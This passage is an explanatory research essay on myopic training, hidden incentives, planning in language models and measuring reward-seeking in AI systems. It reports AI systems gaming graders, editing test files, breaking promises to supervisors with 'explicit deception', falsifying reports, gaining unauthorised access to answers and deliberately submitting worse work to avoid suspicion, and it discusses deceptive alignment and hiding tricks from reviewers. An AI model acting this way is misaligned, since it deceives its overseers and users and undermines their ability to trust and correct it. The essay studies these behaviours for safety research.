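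Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks Move 37 is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. He finds some of the new openings discovered by Go programs more convincing, since people understood them only after playing about ten moves ahead. Filan proposed training a Go program under MONA with approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, to see how far it could surpass that level. Because the rules of Go determine who has won, a faulty reward would not complicate the experiment's measurement of how much ability a program loses under MONA.

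Ngo regards this drawback as the main practical objection to MONA. In ordinary training, a developer can judge a speech by the audience's reaction, but under MONA an overseer has to judge it from the draft alone. Under either method, someone has to predict results that take decades, but many useful results arrive within hours or weeks, and MONA doesn't use them for training.

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers of early-2025 systems to monitor agents more closely and correct hacks as they found them instead of using MONA, since the possible harm was still limited. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They warn that training against a monitor that misses some failures leaves behind the behaviour it can't detect. Their advice assumed that developers would usually notice hacking before it did serious damage, which looks less likely after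 the long-running exploits at OpenAI.

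## Does short-sighted training produce a short-sighted agent?

Myopic training, such as MONA, does not necessarily produce a myopic agent, which is one that ignores later consequences when it makes choices. Some researchers hoped to build myopic agents because such an agent would lack one of the main motives for deceiving its developers.

Suppose a model has a goal that its developers would reject. If the goal concerns long-term outcomes, the model may behave well in training so that training doesn't change the goal, then act on it after release. A myopic agent has no reason to do this, because the plan gives up reward now for influence later. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the choice with a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 in this episode but takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent that wants reward always presses it. Not pressing looks more sensible, but it is the same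 kind of trade that a deceptive agent makes.

Myopia would remove only this one danger, since a myopic agent could still manipulate its overseer on the spot.

### A game against one's past self

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether short-sighted training reliably produces short-sighted behaviour. They were concerned about systems such as news recommenders, which can improve their accuracy by making users more predictable instead of predicting them better. Changing users improves accuracy only later, so training that ignores later reward should not encourage a system to do it. They call an incentive hidden when it exists but the learning method doesn't lead the system to pursue it.

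Their main test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent plays against its own previous move:

| Reward now | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Agent defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Agent cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, whatever the agent did last time. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor, gamma, to 0, so training counted only the current reward. An agent passed the test if it learned to defect, since that meant it was not acting on the incentive to increase future rewards.

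Agents with ordinary training almost always passed. The researchers then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among many learners as they train side by side. At regular intervals, it overwrote the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusted how fast each one learned. Each learner's own training still had a gamma of 0, and the outer loop ranked learners only by their reward on the last step of each interval. Even so, the agents often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals.

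One of two reasons Krueger and colleagues suggest is that the outer loop compares learners after their earlier choices have had time to affect their rewards. A learner that has been cooperating for several steps receives 0 on the last step, while a steady defector receives −0.5, so the loop copies the cooperator. A different outer loop, which maximised total reward over each interval, also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

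The original outer loop produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the loop copies it over another learner. On the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because it defected on the previous step, which makes it the worst of the five. Defection keeps losing its advantage this way, so it doesn't take over. More generally, a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperation tends to coincide with higher rewards even though it lowers the current reward.

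This correlation can mislead a single learner with no outer loop. In this experiment, Q-learning, a standard method, averaged the rewards that each action had earned. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that tends to repeat its previous move mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, so cooperating looks better. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning ended up cooperating most of the time. To get this result, the researchers had to start the agent with an invented memory of a defection that had earned −0.5 and treat its previous move as cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to defect.

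None of these agents could think about the future. In the main experiment, an agent's entire policy was one number that set its probability of defecting. The results therefore show that short-sighted training can produce behaviour that sacrifices present reward for later reward, but not that it can produce an agent that cares about later reward.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then raises the reward of whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating gives it no advantage when the outer loop compares learners. Cooperation fell almost to the level seen without an outer loop, except in small populations with very short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, Q-learning passed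 in every run.

In a more realistic simulation of a news service, showing a topic increased users' interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Swapping barely reduced these changes. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the service come to have different users, so a recommender that fits one copy may not fit the next.

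This experiment used tiny learners and predates the large language models behind today's agents. People have since used it mainly as a warning about selection. One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that standard reinforcement learning selects individual actions and so teaches reward-seeking agents to defect, whereas selecting among whole policies could teach them to collude.

Developers also select among whole policies when they try several training recipes and keep the best model. Someone who trained eight agents with MONA and released the one that earned the most reward over complete tasks would bring back some of the influence of later rewards that MONA had removed. But a single choice among eight agents is weaker selection than thousands of training updates. It is unknown whether such choices are enough to make an agent far-sighted.

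### Other routes to far-sightedness

Selection by an outer loop has experimental support, at least in toy problems. The other proposed routes are partly or wholly conjecture.

A model might become far-sighted by imitating people. Language models learn from text by people who save for retirement and plan careers, and a model can write out how a company's founder would plan the next decade. An agent could adopt such a role and act on its long-term plans, even if its later training counted only immediate reward. Models can clearly imitate this reasoning, but it is a conjecture that doing so would override myopic training.

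Long-term goals may also be simpler. "Make the tests pass" is shorter than "make the tests pass before this episode ends", and both goals earn the same reward in training. If training favours simple goals, it might produce the one without a deadline. This too is a conjecture, since a goal that is short in English may not be simple inside a neural network.

Short-sighted training could also produce a far-sighted agent if the reward arrives immediately but depends on a forecast, as MONA's approval does. Suppose an overseer scores each new software feature by how many customers they expect it to attract over the next year. An agent that learned to make the same forecast would score well by choosing features accordingly, so one-step training would reinforce planning a year ahead. MONA's agents learned to take early steps that helped later ones, but nobody has shown that they made their own forecasts,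 or that they would pursue the predicted outcome once nobody was scoring them.

Cooperation between copies could make even a myopic agent act as if it were far-sighted. In the button example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, suppose the agent in each episode is nearly identical to the one before. It might reason that its predecessor probably made the same choice it is about to make, so pressing would probably leave it with 1 − 10 = −9, while refraining would probably leave it with 0. It would then leave the button alone, even though it doesn't care about the next episode.

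An agent that is merely unsure of the date could reach the same decision. If pressing took 10 from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that thought it had more than a 10% chance of being past that step would expect to lose by pressing.

Both arguments are conjectures about agents that reason in particular ways, and ordinary training discourages that reasoning. By the time an agent faces the button, its predecessor has already chosen, so pressing always adds 1 to the reward that training counts.

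A further conjecture is that training could make a model with the wrong goal far-sighted instead of correcting the goal. Such a model might earn more reward in training if it cared about the long term, because it would then behave well to protect its goal.

### How later words shape earlier computation

Training a language model to predict text can shape its computation at one token to help predict later ones, even though each next-token prediction is scored separately. Nearly all language models are transformers, which compute a set of numbers called hidden states for each token and can reuse them when processing later tokens. The error on a later token therefore depends partly on earlier hidden states, and training adjusts the computation that produced them to reduce that error.

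Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the total training signal as a sum over pairs of positions:

∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_(j ≥ i) ∇_(θ_i) ℓ_j

Here θ_i is the model's parameters as used at position i, and ℓ_j is the loss, or prediction error, at position j. Each term is a gradient, which measures how a small change in θ_i would change ℓ_j. The terms with j = i improve the immediate prediction, while those with j > i adjust the computation at position i to help predict later tokens. So training isn't myopic, even though each loss scores only one token.

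This signal can teach the model to store information that will be useful later, but it doesn't reward the model for choosing a word that makes later words easier to predict. The text is fixed during training, so if the model predicts "dog" where the text has "cat", it still continues from "cat". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own words.

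Wu and colleagues compared two explanations for why hidden states contain information about later text. Under pre-caching, the model computes features that don't help predict the current token because they will help with later ones. Under the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the features that help with the current token also happen to help later. To distinguish between these explanations, Wu and colleagues trained models myopically, removing the gradient terms through which the loss on later tokens shapes computation at earlier ones.

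In an artificial task, an answer sometimes required a calculation on each of the ten previous inputs. Ordinary models learned to do each calculation in advance, which is pre-caching. In one version of the task, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not far below the 1.26 that a model would get by always answering zero. Myopic training did much less harm on natural text. GPT-2, a small model, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier tokens. The myopic model therefore kept most of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest tested, with 2.8 billion parameters.

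Later work has found a larger role for pre-caching in some settings. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports that tiny models trained on children's stories had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The myopic models still learned simple grammar. The paper also points out that a model uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature learned where it is useful can also appear where it isn't. Seemingly useless information in a hidden state therefore doesn't prove that the model is preparing for later words. In Gemma 2, a larger model from Google, the features most useful for predicting several words ahead tended not to be the pre-cached ones, which again fits the breadcrumbs explanation.

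Preparing for later words can also compete with predicting the next one. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) gave transformers one step for storing information and another for predicting. This improved prediction at all five model sizes they tested. In the largest model, loss fell from 2.458 to 2.390. A control with similar extra computation but no separation reached 2.410, so separating the two jobs accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.068 improvement.

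### Planned rhymes

The best-known example of planning in a language model comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "starving rabbit". The researchers found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

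Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed these features and activated one for "green". This made the model more likely to end the line with "green", but only if they intervened at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. They found such features in only about half the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some of the plans.

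Researchers disagree about how common such planning is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report it in 23 open models, some with only 1 billion parameters. They took second lines of couplets that the models had written, removed the last word and hid the first line. The models still supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have been leading towards it.

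Hanna and Ameisen apply a stricter test to the Qwen-3 models, requiring that the internal representation of a future word cause the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that prepare for it. The largest model whose internals they studied, with 14 billion parameters, passed the test over very short distances. For example, a representation of "accountant" led it to write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, changing the planned rhyme often changed the last word, but the new lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did.

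A model's hidden states can contain information about a later word without that information having any effect. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from hidden states at the line break in large models from three families. When they replaced those states with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) likewise found that intervening at the line break had no effect in two much smaller models.

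Even the clearest of these plans covers only a few words, and a plan for a whole novel would still not show concern for what happens after the novel ends. Every term in the training sum links two positions in the same text, so the sum doesn't include how readers react to the text or which text the model has to predict next. Likewise, an agent could plan every move of a two-hour episode and be indifferent to what happens afterward.

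Stronger evidence would be a model that predicted one document badly to get its trainers to give it easier ones later. This could work only if the model's performance affected which documents came next, and none of these text-prediction experiments tested for such behavior.

### No agreed test of a myopic agent

*Open Problems with Myopia* acknowledges that it is unclear what makes an agent's reasoning myopic, and researchers still have no agreed test for it. Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent is myopic. An agent that presses the button may be myopic, or it may be far-sighted and suspect that its developers are testing it. If it doesn't press the button, it may care about the next episode, be cooperating with its copies, or simply have the short-term goal of not pressing buttons. Any sequence of actions is consistent with some short-term goal.

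Comparing ordinary and myopic training measures how much performance a type of model loses on a type of data when training ignores later tokens, so it doesn't test a particular trained model's goals either. Experiments on reward-seeking models test more directly whether goals extend beyond the episode, but researchers still have to infer those goals mostly from behaviour.

Researchers can detect a model planning a rhyme by looking inside it because they know which word to look for, but concern about next year need not correspond to any single word. Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing the causes of broader actions, such as a refusal or a suggestion, but few researchers have tried this. Even a successful trace would show only that a later consequence influenced one decision, not how far ahead the model generally looks.

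## Do trained models come to pursue reward itself, and over what span?

A model trained to make tests pass might acquire coding habits, a preference for working code, or a preference for whatever the grader rewards. All three can earn the same reward in training, but they would lead to different behaviour if the billing agent learned that the grader had started to reward something its developer didn't want, or that nobody would run the tests that day.

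In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued against assuming that a trained agent will want reward. In his view, reward is an event during training that strengthens the computations behind the preceding action. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing images of rubbish and bins at that moment, so training strengthens those computations. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of a rule that might result, which triggers a grabbing movement when a rubbish detector responds to something near the centre of the robot's view. The rule doesn't refer to the button, and training has strengthened only the robot's responses to rubbish, so the robot would have no particular reason to press the button even if it later found out how it worked.

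Reward therefore need not become a goal, but the same mechanism could make it one. If a coding agent's reasoning includes a guess about what the grader checks, and the attempt earns a high reward, training strengthens the habit of guessing. Language models are far more likely than the robot to make such guesses, because they have read a great deal about reinforcement learning and software tests. A rule about rubbish is useless in most other tasks, whereas "work out what earns reward and do it" applies to every task with a grader. An agent trained on thousands of kinds of task might learn that one rule more readily than thousands of separate ones.

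### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

When the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developer intends. To tell the two apart, researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour followed (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. By this definition, a model can seek reward on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation, and it counts as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

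Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because models may suspect a test. One model sided with users over the grader because it reasoned that graders would reward siding with users. The researchers instead trained the model on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as if some fact about the grader were true. Each set of about 4,600 documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI model acting on it, because the model being trained could then have imitated what it read.

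Suppose the documents state that OpenAI's automated grader gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks, and the model starts using them. It may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like single quotation marks too. Early experiments showed a similar inference when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

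For this reason the researchers gave each model two conflicting preferences. One copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks and the leadership prefers double ones, while another copy learned the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, defines the result as

grader gap = rate of single quotation marks in the first copy − rate in the second.

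If the first copy uses them in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. A rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the paper mostly compares log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)) for a rate R, which have no upper or lower limit.

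Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, copies saved at successive points in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three matters of coding style that have no right answer: the type of quotation mark, two ways of building a list, and two ways of handling errors. Besides the preferences of the grader and the leadership, the documents described those of users and those set out in an invented EU law, which served as a control. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the six possible pairs of these four parties, the three style features, and two directions. They then ran the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

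On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the grader was paired with the users, the leadership or the EU law. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, because better absorption should have widened the other gaps too. The researchers also checked longer reasoning and several other differences, and found that none explained the rise.

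The rise was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less consistent on a set of agentic programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. The reason is unknown, but models may seek reward less in the latter two settings or fail to recall the documents there.

### Promises that depend on the grader

Choosing a quotation mark is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't complete the coding work without that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the opposite. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts:

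| Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap between the two conditions rises from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A drive to finish tasks could explain why the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time in the first condition, but not why the rate fell to 9% in the second, where the leadership also wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint followed the grader in both conditions, whether that led it to be dishonest or honest.

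Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so learning that the grader rewards completion had little effect. Nearly all the change came from the copy that learned honesty would be rewarded. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents cut promise-breaking well below its starting rate, perhaps because reading so much about honesty brought honesty to mind, regardless of who was said to want it.

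In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, whether or not the task gets done. It then reasoned that the unit tests would fail if it stopped, planned to make the promise and break it, and called this "explicit deception". The researchers picked this example because it was clear, so it doesn't show how often models reason this way. The gap was also small early in training and large late in training in a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

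If a developer tested the late checkpoint only after it had learned that graders reward honesty, they would see it keep its promise 91% of the time. The developer could learn little from that result about what the checkpoint would do for a customer whose requests no grader sees.

### Testing the measurement

Nobody knows what o3 was aiming at, so the researchers also tried their method on models with known aims. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. For example, when the grader and users disagreed about how to build lists, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader by 81 points.

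The result was less clear for the version trained to please users. When users' and the grader's preferences conflicted, it leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and that this version had learned its new aim least well. Its gaps did move towards users compared with the original. The sign of a single gap is therefore less trustworthy than a change between two versions of the same model, which is the kind of comparison the o3 result relies on.

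A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. Through reinforcement learning on coding problems, both had learned to edit the files containing the unit tests. On the list-building feature, gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap was 33 points before this training and 86 after, while Kimi K2.5's was 2 before and 15 after. These results agree with Redwood's separate impression that gpt-oss-120b developed a stronger tendency to hack.

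The documents never mentioned editing test files, so hacking training seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. Training didn't have to have this effect, since a model could learn to skip difficult tests purely from habit, without reasoning about reward, as Højmark and colleagues note in the shorter account. A model that seeks reward may also behave well as long as good behaviour is what earns it.

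If the same test found no grader gap in another model, that could reflect a real difference between models. The o3 finding comes from one training run of one model family, and a run with less reinforcement learning, or with graders that are harder to predict, might not teach a model to attend to them. But the method can also miss reward-seeking. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model might only mean the recipe didn't suit it. Models could often state an implanted fact when asked directly but still fail to use it in a task. It also matters which parties the documents name, since a model that OpenAI didn't train has little reason to act on the wishes of OpenAI's leadership.

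One way to test whether the method works on this model would be to train the model to hack, then measure it again with the same documents. If a gap then appeared, the earlier null result would be good evidence that the model hadn't been seeking reward.

### Signs of grader awareness in other models

Most direct evidence from other models concerns whether they represent a grader at all. Højmark and colleagues collect several cases from Anthropic's published assessments. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted its output to match. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

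The evidence on Claude Fable 5 is closer to a causal test. The model's internal activity differed between environments that were easy to exploit and ones that weren't, and the difference became clearer during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The model was therefore using the representation to earn reward, but this doesn't show that it would have favoured the grader over its developer if the two had conflicted.

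A model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for such tests. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. Reasoning can also overstate reward-seeking, because a model may think about its grader at length and then do what the user asked.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

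*Physics of RL*, an essay that preceded the o3 results, uses a small mathematical model to ask when reinforcement learning would produce a reward-seeker. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The average reward is then

p·s + (1 − p)·l,

where p is the share of attempts with reasoning about reward, s is the average reward of those attempts, and l is the average reward of the rest. The essay calls l the local skill, because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may not work elsewhere. When p rises slightly, the average reward changes in proportion to s − l, so training pushes p up as long as s is larger than l.

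Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 10% of attempts and passes 70% of those, compared with 50% of the others. Attempts that reason about the grader score above the average reward of 0.52, so training makes them more common. But the other nine-tenths of attempts practice the local skill. If both skills improve equally fast per attempt, the local skill improves nine times as quickly overall. Once it catches up, reasoning about the grader loses its advantage and stops spreading. In a single environment, reward-seeking takes over only if it starts with an advantage that the local skill is slow to close, or if it improves so quickly with practice that it overtakes the local skill.

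Training in more environments can strengthen reward-seeking relative to skills specific to one environment. Practice at working out what graders reward in one environment may help in the next, whereas knowing the quirks of one programming puzzle helps little with another. Suppose each environment passed on a tenth of its push towards reward-seeking to every other. With 101 environments, the push in each would be about 11 times as strong as with one (1 + 100 × 0.1), while the push towards each local skill would stay nearly the same.

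The essay's main prediction is that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplies the required number of environments by a roughly constant factor, so reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, given enough different environments. The pattern held in simulations where environments varied in difficulty and in how similar they were to each other, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as skills specific to each environment.

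These conditions are assumptions, and readers of the essay questioned several. One argued that reasoning about the grader takes effort, so it may not be worth learning if the trained model needs the local skill anyway. Another thought that narrower motives might do better because they make the best strategy in each setting easier to notice. The two skills are also separate in the essay's model, though programming skill presumably helps whether or not one is thinking about the grader. According to the essay, reward-seeking would win more easily if local skills helped it in this way.

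The essay proposes testing the idea on small language models. Researchers would first train a model to reason about reward occasionally, then apply reinforcement learning in single environments to measure how the habit grows and how far it transfers. They would then train on larger and larger sets of environments to test whether the habit can start out rarer and still take over.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. This is a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait, such as reasoning about the grader, more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including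 reward-seeking.

Training on more varied tasks could plausibly make a model more likely to pursue reward itself. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 attempts, either 1,000 on each of 10 tasks or 10 on each of 1,000 tasks. With 10 attempts per task, the model has little chance to learn anything specific to each one, but all 10,000 attempts can still reinforce a strategy that applies to every task, such as pursuing reward. Developers usually add variety to make agents more useful, and it is also the standard remedy when a model has learned the wrong lesson from narrow training. When the wrong lesson is to pursue reward, the prediction is that this remedy could make the problem worse.

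Doing what the developer intends is a strategy that works on every task, just as seeking reward is. The two earn the same reward until a grader rewards something the developer didn't intend, and then reward-seeking earns more. So the advantage of reward-seeking depends on how often graders are wrong as well as on how varied the tasks are. If a developer used 1,000 varied tasks with nearly faultless graders, reward-seeking would have little advantage over doing what the developer intends.

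Developers can also reduce the conflict through inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model in the training prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. An exploit then no longer goes against the developer's instructions. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that reward-seekers or similar models will arise, partly because this technique lets a model with well-intentioned motives earn close to the maximum reward. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that the technique helps, but also that it can leave bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts.

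### What a reward-seeker might count as reward

Even if a model seeks reward, it could be seeking any of several things. The author's reply to a reader of *Physics of RL* lists some ways a model might think of reward: as what the grader wants, as what will update its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or as a number stored at a particular place in memory.

How far ahead a reward-seeking model looks depends on what it treats as reward. A model that wants only to satisfy the grader of its current program has nothing left to aim for after the grader's verdict. A model that cared about updates to its weights might also care about later versions of itself, since the updates affect how those versions behave. If it cared about a stored number, that number could matter to it for as long as the computer exists. In an extreme case, a system meant to improve someone's health would set its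 own reward signal as high as possible and build a fortress around its processors so that nobody could lower it. A coding model that writes single quotation marks to please a grader is doing something much less extreme, and the contrastive experiments give no evidence that o3 would behave like the health system.

### Where an episode ends

Most discussion of how far ahead a reward-seeker looks focuses on the end of the episode. In a 2023 report on AI systems that might scheme against their developers, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that people use "episode" in two ways. An intuitive episode is a unit that seems natural, such as one game or one conversation. The incentivised episode is the period over which training pushes the model to optimise. So far, "episode" has meant only the second kind, where later events don't affect reinforcement.

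An incentivised episode can be shorter than a conversation or cover several of them. If rewards connect separate conversations, a developer could therefore be wrong to assume that training on them makes a model indifferent to the next one. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Krueger and colleagues, each step looked like a separate episode, but selection between learners rewarded cooperation across steps.

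A model's input includes the conversation but usually not the code that assigns credit. If the model learns to pursue "reward in this episode", the span it treats as the episode could match the intuitive unit, the unit over which training incentivises it to optimise, or neither.

Redwood Research distinguishes three goals a model might pursue: the return on its current action, reward for the whole episode, and influence after deployment. The first two can lead to different choices when some rewards arrive before the episode ends. Suppose an episode has rewards of 2, 0 and 10, and at the third step the agent can tamper with the record, which raises the first reward from 2 to 7 and lowers the third by 1. An agent that pursues reward for the whole episode would tamper, because the total rises from 12 to 16. An agent that pursues only the return on its current action would not, because that return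 falls from 10 to 9.

An agent that seeks influence after deployment can also act differently from one that seeks only reward in the episode. Suppose the billing agent could pass its tests by recognising the five sample customers, but expects engineers to read the code the following week and withdraw the model if they find the trick. An agent that wants to stay in use then has a reason to write code that works for any customer, or to hide the trick better, while the review gives an agent that cares only about reward in the episode no reason to do either.

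A case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, cited by Højmark and colleagues, shows how hard it is to infer a motive from such behaviour. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is equally consistent with a model concerned about its future and one that expected the check to come before its score was final.

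### Would a reward-seeker look past the episode?

The main argument that reward-seekers will care only about reward within the current episode is that training penalises them for caring about later reward. In the example of the button that takes reward away from the next episode, a model that refuses to press it earns 1 less in the current episode each time, so training makes refusal less likely. If such choices were common and varied in training, a model that cared about later reward would keep earning less than one that didn't.

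Much of training may contain no such choice. For example, a coding problem with a pass-or-fail test offers few ways to give up reward now for reward in another episode. On such problems, a model that wants reward indefinitely and one that wants it only until submission would both just try to pass. Training then doesn't favour either motive, and the result depends on which one the model was more likely to form. The conjecture that goals without a deadline are simpler suggests that the longer-term motive is more likely. So does the model's poor knowledge of where episodes end, since it would struggle to limit its concern to a period whose boundaries it doesn't know.

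A model might also seek reward now to protect a goal that its developers would otherwise train away. Højmark and colleagues count this as reward-seeking too, because it looks the same as ordinary reward-seeking while a grader is present. When no grader is watching, such a model would start to pursue the goal it was protecting, whereas a model that simply wants approval has nothing definite to aim at.

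The span affects how worried people are. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning at the end of the capabilities run recalls that a common first reaction was to think the model was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and to find the results less concerning for that reason. Such a model has no motive to behave well for months to gain power later, and its developers could, in principle, keep it in line by rewarding good behaviour in each episode.

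That reassurance has limits even if the description is right. The promise-breaking model did its harm within a single short task. An on-episode reward-seeker also cares about reward for as long as the episode lasts, so if developers begin training agents on projects that run for weeks before any reward, it would care about reward weeks away. And offering reward for good behaviour works only where someone can tell good behaviour from bad. Even if the billing agent had reliably aimed at the verdict it received in its first two hours, that wouldn't help the engineer who inherits its forty copies of the tax rate in January.

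The contrastive experiments can't show which kind of reward-seeker the late o3 checkpoint was. A model would break its promise to finish the task whether it wanted reward for the current action, reward for the episode, or reward as protection for some later aim. Højmark and colleagues suggest using their method to measure other dispositions, which could in principle include the span over which a model seeks reward. One copy of a model would learn that giving up some score in the present task leads graders to treat later tasks more generously, and another copy would learn that it has no later effect. If the first copy gave up more score than the second, it would be seeking reward beyond the current episode. However, models recalled implanted beliefs less reliably in complex settings, and the researchers expect this to limit the method on the long tasks where an agent's span would matter most.

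## What follows when preferences reverse as time passes?

An agent can look far ahead and still abandon its plans. It may prefer one future outcome to another today, then reverse that preference when both are closer, even though it has learned nothing new and nobody has tried to change its mind. Economists call preferences time-inconsistent if they reverse just because time passes.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership brings a reward of −1. Exercising, one step later, brings −16, and enjoying the benefits, a step after that, brings 30. The agent can go home instead of buying or instead of exercising, for a reward of 0. It weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t), which is a form of hyperbolic discounting. At the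 start, the full plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so the agent buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and the agent would rather go home.

This can't happen with a constant discount factor, γ. Both before and after buying, the agent judges that exercising after the purchase is worthwhile if 30γ is more than 16, or γ is above about 0.53. Buying is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.59, so an agent patient enough to buy the membership is also patient enough to use it.

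People often behave like the hyperbolic agent. Many would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but change their minds 30 days later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow.

### Which ways of discounting are consistent?

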